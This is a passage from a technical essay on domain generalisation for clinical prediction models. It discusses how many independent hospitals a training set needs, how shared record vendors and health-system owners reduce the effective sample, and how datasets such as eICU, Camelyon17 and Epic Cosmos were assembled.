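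Dwork, Hu and Shao give no constants, but the same argument gives exact numbers for a finite list of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that an unsuitable one passes in every training hospital is at most 1,000(1 − γ)ⁿ. For γ = 0.1, this falls below 5% at n = 94. About 3,000 patients from each hospital would be enough to measure all the error rates to within 5 points, also with 95% confidence. If some candidate has an error rate of at most 20% everywhere, the chosen one has an error rate of at most 30% in every training hospital and in at least 90% of all hospitals.

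The uniform bound for quantile risk minimisation required about 32,500 hospitals for a similar tolerance. The difference is so large partly because that bound requires estimating whole risk curves, while this one only requires ruling out predictors that pass in every training hospital but often fail in others.

The proof assumes that some predictor does well in every hospital, which may not be true. One hospital with scrambled records would be enough to break the assumption, and the training rule would then sacrifice accuracy everywhere else to reduce the error there. The team can check for this problem after training, because the proof uses the assumption only to show that the chosen predictor has a low error in every training hospital, and the team can measure those errors. It can't check in the same way that the hospitals were drawn independently.

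The lower bound comes from a constructed example. Q gives most of its weight to one easy domain, where every candidate is perfect, and divides the remaining 4γ equally among d rare ones. Each rare domain has two possible versions, and no predictor does well in both. A learner that has not seen a rare domain can only guess which version it is, so it has to see about half of them. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{d}{16\gamma}$$

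domains, even with unlimited data from each. For d = 50 and γ = 0.1, that is at least 32.

The lower bound differs from the upper one by a factor of log² n, and it is for a learner that must meet a slightly stricter error rate, about 26% when τ is 30% and the margin is 5 points. It also applies to the original family plus a few artificial domains. Without the artificial domains the bound can fail, because if no two domains share any kind of patient, a learner that knows the family can choose the best predictor for all of them without collecting any data.

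### Why specialised methods tied with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed with seven image data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of selecting the final model. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed for domain generalisation.

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute poor domain generalisation to the small number of training domains. DomainBed's data sets have three to six domains each, one of which is held back for testing. WILDS, a collection with more realistic data, includes a set of tumour images from only five hospitals.

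Their hardness theorem concerns average error over Q. They compare a learner with the best possible classifier for the mixture of all domains, and show that for some Q its excess error is at least

$$c \min\left\{\frac{V-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{V-1}{n}}\right\},$$

where V is the VC dimension, c is a constant and h measures how strongly the domains agree about the right label. When they barely agree, an excess error of ε takes on the order of V/ε² domains. The domains are i.i.d., and the bound holds even with unlimited data from each.

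In the hard case behind the theorem, random bits determine each domain's labels. Suppose all patients of a certain type get the same label within a hospital, but each hospital's label is chosen at random, with one label favoured by 55 to 45. A million records from one hospital then give only one random draw of that type's label. A majority vote would need about 270 hospitals to identify the favoured label with 95% confidence.

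This example is a worst case. Even its best predictor is wrong 45% of the time on average, so it has no universally good predictor of the kind that Dwork, Hu and Shao assume. A worst case doesn't imply that every method must fail on a particular benchmark, although Wang, Wu and Zhang write that their theorem predicts such failures.

One of their examples is ColoredMNIST, a data set in which the relation between colour and label reverses in the test domain. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training and 13 specialised methods scored between 20% and 28% in that domain, below the 50% expected from guessing. But the paper's own method scored 59.9% with the same two training domains.

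Wang, Wu and Zhang also ran an experiment on ColoredMNIST with more domains. In each training domain, colour disagreed with the label at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the test domain the rate was one half, so colour carried no information and the best possible accuracy was 75%. Accuracy there rose as follows:

| Training domains | Ordinary training | IRM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.4% |
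| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

This happens because, with four domains, the average rate is typically about 14 percentage points from one half, so colour still helps to predict the label in the pooled data. With 192 domains, the gap is about 2 points, so colour helps very little. The test was also easier than the standard one, because a model that relies entirely on colour scores 50% when colour is uninformative, as it was here, but only 10% when the relation is reversed, as in the standard test.

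These results support the claim that a shortage of domains lowers accuracy. They don't explain why specialised methods failed to beat ordinary training, because even with 192 domains, MLDG, the best of the five specialised methods in the main results, was only 0.2 points ahead.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests a different reason. On most problems, specialised methods had a smaller gap than ordinary training between their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar domains, but they were still less accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The proposed explanation is that the penalties these methods add make them fit the training data less well, which lowers their accuracy on unfamiliar domains by more than the smaller gap raises it.

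In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) point instead to how much the training domains differ. They trained on two ColoredMNIST domains at a time and tested on the one where the link between colour and label is reversed. When colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time in training, ordinary training scored 28.3%. When they replaced the 80% domain with one at 50%, it scored 49.5%. This lowered the average match from 85% to 70%, which made colour a weaker clue than shape. Quantile risk minimisation scored 27.8% and 48.3% on the same two pairs, well below what Eastwood and colleagues had achieved by tuning on test-domain data.

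The experiment shows that the number of domains isn't all that matters, since it used two domains both times. But a collector who picks extreme hospitals to increase the differences between domains no longer has a random sample, so the guarantees that depend on random sampling no longer apply.

The tie has a more general explanation. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives an upper bound on the excess average error of ordinary training, which shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of domains. The hardness theorem has the same rate, so when nothing restricts how domains may differ, no method can improve on ordinary training by much more than a constant factor in the worst case. To do better, a specialised method needs an assumption about the shift that is true of the data, and a single assumption is unlikely to hold throughout a benchmark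 that mixes photographs, sketches and coloured digits.

### How much data each domain needs

Most of these theorems assume plentiful data within each domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, tries to work out how much is enough. In the notation used for hospitals, with n domains and m examples from each, the criterion is

$$m \ge \frac{\chi}{2\varepsilon^2 n} + \frac{\kappa v}{\varepsilon\mu}.$$

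Here ε is the tolerated excess error, v is the VC dimension, μ measures how clear-cut the labels are, χ depends on the confidence level and the range of the loss, and κ is a factor that varies slowly with m. The first term falls as the number of domains, n, rises, but the second does not depend on n. With Zheng's illustrative values and ε = 0.1, the criterion is 921/n + 50 examples per domain. Ten domains would need about 142 examples each and 100 domains about 59, but each domain would need at least 50 however many there were.

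The proof has a serious problem. It requires the pooled predictor to fit the training data at least as well, on average, as predictors fitted to each domain separately. This is true only if one predictor fits every training domain best. Otherwise the separate predictors fit better, because each has only its own domain to fit. If two hospitals give the same patients opposite labels, each hospital's own predictor can be perfect, but any shared one is wrong half the time. Zheng's bound would still fall to zero as the number of patients grew.

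Whether each domain needs a minimum number of examples depends on the goal. If the goal is low average error and the domains are i.i.d., there is no minimum. For example, taking one patient from each of a million hospitals gives an ordinary i.i.d. sample from the mixture of all hospitals, so standard learning theory applies.

A guarantee about individual hospitals needs enough examples from each one, because the error rate on the mixture doesn't show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao require on the order of (v + log(n/δ))/ε² examples per domain to estimate error rates to within ε. This number grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of domains, and it grows because the estimates must be accurate in every domain at once.

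Zheng also differs from the others in having no Q. The domains are independent, but each has its own distribution. The bound on error in new domains therefore includes their average distance from the training domains, and adding more domains or examples does not remove that term. Zheng ran no experiments to test the criterion.

### Predicting a set of labels

A predictor's task may be easier if it can give more than one answer. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that return a set of possible labels, such as two diagnoses for a doctor to consider. A predictor succeeds in a domain if, for every label, the set includes that label in at least a chosen share, such as 90%, of the cases where that label is correct. The aim is to succeed in as many domains as possible while keeping the sets small, because a predictor that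 always listed every diagnosis would succeed in every domain without helping the doctor choose between them.

Tsibulsky and colleagues also assume i.i.d. domains. They define a domain-level VC dimension much like the domain shattering dimension, but with no margin between success and failure. If this dimension is finite, the number of domains needed to estimate every predictor's failure rate to within ε grows with the dimension divided by ε². For linear predictors with a single input, the dimension is at most twice the number of labels. With two or more inputs it is infinite, so no number of domains gives a guarantee that covers all linear predictors and every possible Q.

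To get a finite number, they restrict the shift. For each label, the inputs must follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same shape in every domain, apart from its centre and overall scale. With p inputs and k labels, the required number of domains is then of order

$$\frac{k^2\,(p + \log(k/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Their training method, SET-COVER, minimises the size of the sets while requiring 90% coverage of each label in every training domain. They compared it with a simpler method, robust conformal prediction, which sets a threshold for each label in each training domain and includes a label if it passes any of its thresholds. The table shows the share of test domains with at least 90% coverage of every label, with the median set size in brackets.

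| Data | Ordinary training | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (tumour images, 2 labels) | 63% (1.00) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| FMoW (satellite images, 3 labels) | 8% (1.00) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs, 3 labels) | 71% (1.00) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

On the tumour images, robust conformal prediction succeeded in the most domains, but often by returning both labels, which gives a pathologist no useful information. SET-COVER gained less on these images but kept its prediction sets small. On the satellite images, SET-COVER was clearly better than either alternative.

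### Where the assumptions agree and differ

The most recent of these bounds also requires i.i.d. domains. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of domains as a curved space and derives a bound that depends on its curvature. (Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels.) The paper assumes covariate shift and draws the training domains independently from a meta-distribution restricted to domains near a common reference. It then applies McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent inputs is likely to stray from its average.

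| Result | How domains arise | Main further assumption | Domains needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork, Hu and Shao | I.i.d. from Q | One predictor does well in every domain | About d/γ, ignoring logarithms |
| Wang, Wu and Zhang | I.i.d. from Q | None about the shift, worst case over Q | At least order V/ε² when domains barely agree |
| Tsibulsky and colleagues | I.i.d. from Q | Gaussian inputs of a common shape | Order k²p/ε², ignoring logarithms |
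| Wang, Bai and colleagues | I.i.d. from a restricted Q | Covariate shift, domains near a reference | Order 1/ε² for the domain-level confidence term, with a factor for curvature |
| Zheng | Independent, no common Q | Bounded loss, clear-cut labels | No number removes the shift term |

All four results with a Q imply that more data from the same domains can't make up for having too few domains. Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the number of domains required in the result that assumes some predictor does well in every domain, but quadruples it in the other three. Someone collecting data would therefore benefit a lot from knowing whether such a predictor exists, and a pilot study in a few dozen randomly drawn hospitals could give some indication.

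### When a count of domains is not a count of draws

The n in these formulas counts independent draws, so clustering weakens these guarantees as it weakened the quantile bound. Suppose a predictor fails in 10% of hospitals. A team that draws 100 hospitals independently has about a 0.003% chance of including none of the failing ones. If the failing hospitals are all the hospitals in five of the country's 50 regions, and the team's 100 hospitals come from ten regions drawn at random, that chance rises to about a third.

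Published experiments have the same problem. In the Camelyon data, Tsibulsky and colleagues treated each of 43 patients as a domain, but the patients came from only five hospitals. If patients were assigned to training and testing at random, most test patients would share a hospital with some training patients. The results are therefore informative about new patients at those hospitals, but much less informative about patients at other hospitals.

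Wang, Bai and colleagues tested whether more domains help by comparing one, two, three and six training domains. They made the six by blending image features from pairs of the original three. The gap between training and test error shrank in most cases, and blending may well improve a model. But the blends depend entirely on the three originals, so the six domains can't serve as independent inputs to McDiarmid's inequality.

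For many benchmarks it isn't clear what an independent draw would be. PACS, one of DomainBed's data sets, has four domains: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers chose these styles because they look different, and didn't draw them from a population of styles. There is therefore no Q that a guarantee could apply to, and adding a fifth style chosen the same way would not create one.

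## Hospitals that share vendors, owners and funders

Hospitals, unlike styles of picture, form a population that a collector could list and sample from. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) reports 6,100 hospitals in the United States, of which 5,121 are community hospitals, a category that excludes federal and psychiatric hospitals. But most hospitals belong to a larger organisation, and three companies supply records software to about four fifths of the market, so hospitals do not operate separately.

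Ties like these do not break the i.i.d. assumption by themselves. If a collector draws two hospitals by lot from the whole country, learning that one uses a certain company's software doesn't change the chance that the other does. Q just contains many hospitals with that software. Independence fails when the collector uses these ties to recruit, for example by signing one agreement with a health system and receiving data from all its hospitals. It fails in the same way when the collector picks hospitals from a single region. If the collector recruits only hospitals with one company's software for a model meant for the whole country, identical distribution fails too.

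### Records software

Staff use an electronic health record system to order tests, enter diagnoses and chart vital signs, so the software affects nearly every input to a model trained on records. KLAS Research, a firm that collects data on healthcare software, publishes a yearly report on which vendors supply these systems. The latest edition, *US Acute Care EHR Market Share 2026* (Tate and Warburton, 2026), covers purchases during 2025. Epic Systems had 43.7% of acute care hospitals and 56.9% of hospital beds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Epic's hospitals therefore have about 70% more beds on average than the rest.

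*Hospital Certified Health IT Developers* (2026), from the federal health-IT office ONC, covers 4,058 hospitals that reported their software to a Medicare programme in 2024.

| Vendor | Share of hospitals, KLAS, 2025 | Hospitals reporting a product to Medicare, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% | 1,951 (48%) |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% | 999 (25%) |
| MEDITECH | 14.7% | 716 (18%) |
| TruBridge | 7.6% | 362 (9%) |
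| Altera | 2.9% | 263 (6%) |
| Others | 9.2% | 2,147 (53%) |

The columns differ because they measure different things. KLAS counts signed contracts and includes some specialty hospitals, and its shares add up to 100%. Hospitals in the Medicare programme named 88 developers in total, and each hospital can report products from several, so those shares overlap. Epic has close to half the hospitals in both columns.

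Two hospitals drawn at random have about a 27% chance of sharing a vendor, calculated by summing the squares of KLAS's vendor shares. The chance that two beds drawn at random are both in Epic hospitals is 32%.

Hospitals that share a vendor may also be linked in other ways. Only two systems with more than ten hospitals chose new records software in 2025, and both chose Epic for the whole enterprise. Many of the executives who picked Epic said they wanted to exchange data easily with regional partners, so a hospital's vendor depends partly on what its neighbours use. Some independent hospitals are also linked to a larger system through their software. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* describes Epic's Community Connect, through which smaller organisations align with a larger health system that already uses Epic. Seven standalone hospitals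 with fewer than 200 beds chose Community Connect in 2025, and a register of owners would list them as independent.

Two hospitals with the same vendor may use different software. About 45% of MEDITECH's acute care hospitals still use one of its older platforms. A collector who records only the vendor's name will miss that difference.

### Owners

According to the American Hospital Association, 3,567 community hospitals, or 70%, belonged to a health system in fiscal 2024. A system can own, lease or sponsor its hospitals, or manage them under contract, so some ties are stronger than others. An earlier edition of the association's figures, *Fast Facts* (2025), counted 397 systems, an average of roughly nine community hospitals each. Their sizes varied widely, with 219 systems having five hospitals or fewer and six having at least 100.

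Godwin, Levinson and Neuman (2026), in *One or Two Health Systems Controlled the Entire Market*, found that the share of non-federal general hospitals in health systems rose from 56% in 2010 to 69% in 2024. Of the hospitals in systems, 52% belonged to a system with at least 15 hospitals and 19% to a system with at least 50. ASPE (2023), a policy office in the US health department, counted nine chains with at least 50 hospitals each.

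Ownership is also concentrated locally. Godwin and colleagues found that one or two health systems controlled the entire market for inpatient care in 47% of metropolitan areas. A collector who recruits every general hospital in one of those areas may still have hospitals belonging to only one or two owners.

Some hospital owners write their own software. In 2023, 139 hospitals reported a product from HCA Healthcare's technology group, according to ONC's *Certified Health IT Developers Reported by Hospitals* (2025). A model that depends on how such a product stores data could fail across a chain, and it would be hard to tell whether the owner or the software was the cause.

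A collector can recruit dozens of hospitals through one negotiation with a health system, but recruiting only through systems gives the 30% of community hospitals outside them no chance of selection. This excludes more rural hospitals than urban ones as a share of each group, since 47% of rural general hospitals are outside any system, compared with 20% in urban areas. Recruiting more systems would reduce dependence among the sampled hospitals, but would still leave out rural hospitals that don't belong to a system.

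### Scanners and funders

A model's reading of a medical image depends on the machine that took the image. *A Survey on Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Niu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) lists the device's manufacturer and the scanning protocol among the causes of differences between sites. Images from two hospitals with the same make of scanner and the same protocol therefore have fewer reasons to differ. The survey is evidence that sharing a manufacturer can make hospitals' images more alike, but not of how many hospitals share one.

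There is little evidence about funders. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, pays nearly all general hospitals. In the analysis by Godwin and colleagues, the cost reports it requires covered 98% of general hospitals in metropolitan areas. Federal money has also affected how hospitals keep records. In *ONC*, a trade-press article about data from the federal health IT office, Kobus-McAllister credits programmes under the HITECH Act with getting hospitals to adopt certified record systems faster. Fewer than 10% of hospitals had fully electronic records in 2008, and more than 99% had a certified system by 2024.

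A payer that funds almost every hospital in the country can get them to record the same things in similar ways. But because nearly all American hospitals share this payer, it can't make one sample of them less representative than another. The shared payer would matter if the model were used abroad or if the payer changed its rules. None of this evidence measures whether a model makes similar errors at hospitals with a common funder. The organisation that funds the data collection probably matters more, because it often determines which hospitals take part.

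### How errors come to move together

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, describe how a model can learn a hospital's own practices. Suppose a hospital's protocol for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, requires a specific set of tests whenever a doctor suspects infection. A model trained there can learn to look for the tests rather than for signs of the disease. It will do well at that hospital but worse at one with a different protocol.

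Now suppose the owner sets the protocol, so all ten of its hospitals order the same tests. The model does well in all ten, but badly in all of another owner's hospitals, which order different tests. Software can have the same effect. A model that relies on a box for suspected infection in one vendor's form fails wherever another vendor's form lacks that box. With scanners, the model might rely on a shade of colour or a pattern of noise.

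A simple model of the error rate in hospital i separates these influences:

$$R_i = \mu + u_{\text{vendor}(i)} + w_{\text{owner}(i)} + c_i.$$

Here μ is the average error rate, u is an effect common to all hospitals with the same vendor, w is common to all hospitals with the same owner, and c belongs to the hospital alone. If these effects are independent of each other, the correlation between two hospitals is the share of the variance that comes from the effects they have in common. Suppose vendors account for 5% of the variance, owners for 25% and individual hospitals for 70%. Two hospitals with the same vendor but different owners then have a correlation of 0.05, and two with the same vendor and the same owner have a correlation of 0.3. (These percentages are invented.)

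The correlation also depends on the target population. If the model will only run in hospitals that use the same vendor's software, u is the same in all of them, so it becomes part of the average and no longer makes one hospital informative about another.

### What 100 hospitals are worth

Suppose a collector tests a predictor in n hospitals, recruited as systems of b hospitals each. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the predictor meets its target in hospital i and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the share of all hospitals where it does, and let ρ be the correlation between two hospitals in the same system. The variance of the measured share is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to p(1 − p). Each hospital also has b − 1 partners in its system, which adds n(b − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). This gives

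$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(b-1)\rho\big].$$

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent hospitals, so the bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of hospitals by it gives the effective number, meaning the number of independent hospitals that would estimate the share equally well. For 100 hospitals recruited as ten systems of ten, with a correlation of 0.3,

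$$1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7, \qquad \frac{100}{3.7} \approx 27.$$

Suppose the predictor fails in 10% of hospitals overall, and failures within a hospital system have a correlation of 0.3. If it fails in one hospital, the chance that it also fails in another hospital of the same system is 37%. If the predictor meets its target in 90 of 100 independent hospitals, the standard error of that share is 3 percentage points. If the 100 hospitals instead belong to ten systems of ten, the standard error is 5.8 points.

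The effective number depends heavily on how the collector spreads the 100 hospitals:

| Recruitment | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 systems of 25 | 29 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 systems of 10 | 53 | 27 | 18 |
| 20 systems of 5 | 71 | 45 | 33 |
| 50 systems of 2 | 91 | 77 | 67 |

Adding hospitals from the same systems soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.3, a single system is worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent hospitals, however many it contributes, so ten systems are worth at most 33. If a collector already has ten hospitals from each of ten systems, adding ten from each of three new systems raises the total to the equivalent of about 35 independent hospitals, which is more than any number of further hospitals from the original systems could provide.

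A shared vendor can do more damage than a shared owner, even if its effect on each pair of hospitals is much weaker, because it connects many more pairs. Suppose all ten systems use the same records software, and hospitals in different systems have a correlation of 0.05 for that reason. Each hospital now has nine partners at 0.3 and 90 at 0.05, so the design effect is

$$1 + 9 \times 0.3 + 90 \times 0.05 = 8.2,$$

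and the 100 hospitals are worth about 12. The weak vendor tie adds 4.5 to the design effect, while the much stronger tie within each system adds only 2.7. This applies when the model is also meant for hospitals with other vendors' software.

The effective number describes the variance of an average, so a collector can't simply replace 100 with 27 in the bounds from earlier sections. Suppose a predictor fails in 10% of hospitals. The chance that a sample contains none of the failures is about 6% for 27 independent hospitals. For ten systems of ten hospitals with a correlation of 0.3, the chance depends on more than the correlation. It is about 1.2% if the failure rate varies smoothly from system to system (following a beta distribution), and about 0.1% if three systems in ten, on average, always succeed or fail as a block while hospitals in the others are independent. All three figures are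 far above the 0.003% for 100 independent hospitals.

The calculation also assumes that the ten systems are a random sample. If they took part because they had good data teams, the collector has the equivalent of 27 independent hospitals from the wrong distribution. Selecting systems or hospitals at random would address that, and the design effect would then measure only how much clustering reduces the effective sample size.

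### How three well-known collections came about

*The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the most widely used sources of intensive-care records. The database covers 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients in 335 units at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. All these hospitals were customers of a programme run by Philips, which sells intensive-care equipment. Remote staff in the programme watch patients around the clock and alert bedside staff. Care providers document their work mainly in the programme's software, eCareManager, and Philips archives the data.

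The database contains a random sample of patients within hospitals, with each hospital's share of stays kept the same as in the Philips archive. The patients are therefore close to a fair draw from their hospitals, but the hospitals are a convenience sample of those that bought the service.

The common software makes the hospitals look more alike than they would in their own records. Staff chose diagnoses and treatments from drop-down lists in eCareManager, and each hospital's laboratory tests were converted to a common set of 158. The hospitals' data still differ. For example, only 152 of the 208 have any data on drug infusions, and many have no microbiology results because staff had to enter those by hand.

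The team removed the hospitals' identities to protect privacy. The hospital table includes region, teaching status and number of beds, but region is missing for 12.5% of hospitals and number of beds for 20.1%. Without names, a researcher can't look up which hospitals have the same owner, and so can't calculate a design effect for ownership or keep all of one owner's hospitals out of training.

Camelyon17, the collection of tumour images, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes lymph node slides collected from five Dutch centres to cover a wide range of staining and image appearance, but scanned on only three machines. Slides from Radboud University Medical Center, Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital and Rijnstate Hospital were all scanned on one machine at Radboud. Utrecht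 used a Hamamatsu scanner, and LabPON, a pathology laboratory, used one made by Philips.

The number of domains depends on what causes the errors. If they come from the way each laboratory stains its slides, there may be five domains. If they come from the scanner, there are three, and holding out Rijnstate leaves two centres in training whose slides went through the same machine. Holding out Utrecht is a harder and more informative test, because the model has seen no slides from its scanner in training.

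Two further choices by the organisers limit what the collection can show about hospitals in general. They selected slides at random within categories of tumour spread, because most lymph nodes contain no tumour and a simple random sample would have needed far more slides. The share of slides with tumours therefore reflects this design rather than each centre's patients. They also grouped slides from the same centre into artificial patients for a competition. Tsibulsky and colleagues treated these artificial patients as separate domains, but the grouping is another reason not to count them as independent draws.

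The largest collections now come from records vendors. Epic's Cosmos pools records from health systems that use its software, and Epic's *Cosmos* page lists 2,358 hospitals and 310 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) trained Comet, a family of models that predict the next event in a patient's history, on the records of 118 million of these patients. Without further training for each task, Comet generally matched or beat models built for a single task on 78 tasks, such as predicting a diagnosis or a return to hospital. Its performance improved steadily with more data and larger models.

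Waxler and colleagues set aside a random 10% of patients to test Comet. This is a sound test of how Comet will perform on new patients in the 310 health systems that contributed data. But the test patients came from the same health systems as the training patients, so the results give no direct evidence about other health systems or another vendor's software. If we treat Epic as a single draw from the range of vendors and assume a correlation of 0.05 between any two of its hospitals, the 2,358 hospitals provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding another 1,000 Epic hospitals would hardly change that number.

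A good defence of this design is that Epic makes Cosmos data and the tools based on them available only to health systems that contribute. If Comet is used only within that group, the training hospitals are the target population, and there are no unseen hospitals until a new system joins. Waxler and colleagues also note that the American patients in Cosmos largely match census data. That supports claims about patients, but data that match the census in age and ethnicity can still contain only one vendor's way of recording a diagnosis.

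A better test for new members would be easy to run. The team could hold out all patients from 31 of the 310 health systems, instead of 10% of patients from every system, and measure how much performance drops. Testing on hospitals that use other vendors would require data from outside Cosmos.

### How much performance varies between hospitals

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, ran an early comparison of eight training methods, including ordinary training, on medical data. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from eICU data, with American regions as domains. They trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South. The other tasks used four collections of chest X-rays. For these, they trained on two American collections and tested on PadChest, from a hospital outside the United States. They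 measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Task | Trained at the test site | Ordinary training elsewhere | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (eICU, South) | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.856 |
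| Eight X-ray findings (PadChest) | 0.894 | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays (PadChest) | 0.841 | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.600 |

On the X-rays, performance fell by up to 0.12 at a new hospital, and no specialised method consistently recovered the loss. CORAL had the best result for pneumonia, but it was within the variation between repeated runs of ordinary training. In eICU there was no loss. A model trained in other regions did at least as well in the South as one trained there, so the South was not really a new domain.

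Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that region made so little difference because, with 208 hospitals in the database, nearly every test hospital has a similar one in training. That is plausible, but the hospitals also share Philips's software and remote monitoring, which would remove some of the differences that cause trouble elsewhere. And each regional figure is an average over many hospitals, so a model could do badly in a few southern hospitals without changing it much. The published results can't separate these explanations. The second would make eICU a poor guide to hospitals outside the programme, and the third to the hospitals inside it where a model does worst.

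Rockenschaub and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared eICU with other collections. They combined it with a Dutch source, a Swiss source and MIMIC, which comes from a hospital in Boston, for a total of 334,812 intensive-care stays. Their models predicted death, kidney injury and sepsis. The largest drop in AUROC between sources was 0.21, when a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch data was tested on eICU. Models trained on either American source transferred better, especially to the other American source.

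A model can score as well at a new hospital as it did at its original one and still do much worse than a model trained at the new hospital. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC, but a model trained on MIMIC scored 0.824 on MIMIC. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model at the test site for comparison, which is useful for any collector who can get enough data from the new hospital.

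Training on several sources together reduced the losses. The pooled model usually did about as well on a new source as the best model from any single source, with some exceptions for kidney injury. It also often overestimated patients' risks, so a new hospital would have to adjust the model's probabilities before using them.

Five specialised methods did not consistently outperform pooled training. One of them, VREx, which is designed to equalise risks across domains, raised the score for kidney injury on the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it on all three other sources, in one case from 0.804 to 0.656. With only four sources, such a pattern could easily change if a fifth were added.

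The four sources are also very unequal as domains. One contains 208 hospitals, and treating it as a single domain hides the variation between them. The results show that performance can change a lot from one collection to another, but not what share of hospitals would have a large drop. A collector would need to know that share to make a guarantee about most hospitals.

### The correlation nobody in these studies measured

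Neither comparison estimates the correlation in model error between hospitals with the same owner or the same vendor, so the 0.3 for owners in the worked example and the 0.05 for vendors are assumptions. Differences between data collections cannot provide these estimates, because collections differ in country, patients, software and much else at once.

Estimating the correlation within hospital systems requires testing one fixed predictor separately in several hospitals from each of many systems. The public version of eICU includes the hospitals but omits their owners' names. The organisations behind Cosmos have both the hospital data and the owners' names, so they could probably make the estimate now. They could not estimate the correlation within vendors this way, because all their hospitals use the same vendor.

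A small study would not estimate the correlation precisely. If performance scores are roughly normally distributed and the true correlation is 0.3, a study of ten systems with ten hospitals each would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.13. The 95% range would run from about 0.05 to 0.55, so the effective number of hospitals could be anywhere between 17 and 70. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 60 systems of that size.

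## Drawing 100 hospitals at random

The hospitals in eICU were Philips's customers and those in Cosmos are Epic's, so neither collection is a random sample of American hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues propose a way of collecting data that would come closer to the i.i.d. assumption:

1. Select 100 US hospitals at random.
2. Gather data from these hospitals and label them.
3. Train the system with the desired α.
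4. Deploy it to all US hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about α.

They concede that this may seem expensive and slow, and that new hospitals could upset it. They did not try it themselves.

The last step guarantees success in a share of hospitals, but not how well the system will perform there. With α = 0.9, a system whose quantile risk is an error rate of 30% would still count as a success in 90% of hospitals. A buyer would do better to set a target first, such as an error rate of at most 10%, and then find the share of hospitals where the system meets it. The quantile theorem guarantees nothing with only 100 hospitals, so the buyer has to estimate that share by testing the system.

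### Why a random draw copes with shared vendors

Eastwood and colleagues say that hospitals are rarely i.i.d., partly because they share funders and service providers. Their first step, drawing hospitals at random from a list, removes most of this problem, at least for the hospitals on the list.

Take a finished predictor and a complete list of N hospitals. Let zᵢ be 1 if the predictor meets its target in hospital i and 0 if it doesn't, and let P be the share of hospitals on the list where it does. Nobody knows these values, but they are fixed. The only thing left to chance is which hospitals the team draws. If every set of n hospitals is equally likely, the share p̂ in the sample satisfies

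$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = P, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{P(1-P)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}.$$

Neither formula has a term for vendors or owners, because here the collector draws each hospital separately. The design effect for health systems arose because the collector added hospitals ten at a time.

Suppose the predictor fails in every hospital that uses Epic's software, about 44% of the total, and works everywhere else. A random draw of 100 from 6,100 hospitals would include 44 that use Epic, give or take five. The estimated share of hospitals where the predictor fails would be exactly as precise if the same number of hospitals failed but had nothing in common.

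This reasoning is called design-based inference. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (Olsen, 2022) contrasts it with model-based inference. Design-based claims rely on each site's chance of selection, which the researcher sets, while model-based claims rely on a theory of how results vary from site to site, and that theory may be wrong. The model of error rates above, with its vendor and owner effects, is one such theory.

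The draw also determines Q, which gives every hospital on the list the same probability. If the team put each hospital back on the list before the next draw, the domains would be exactly i.i.d. In practice nobody wants the same hospital twice, so the draws are exchangeable and very slightly dependent. The dependence is harmless, since for 100 hospitals out of 6,100 it makes the standard error 0.8% smaller.

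### Where the protection ends

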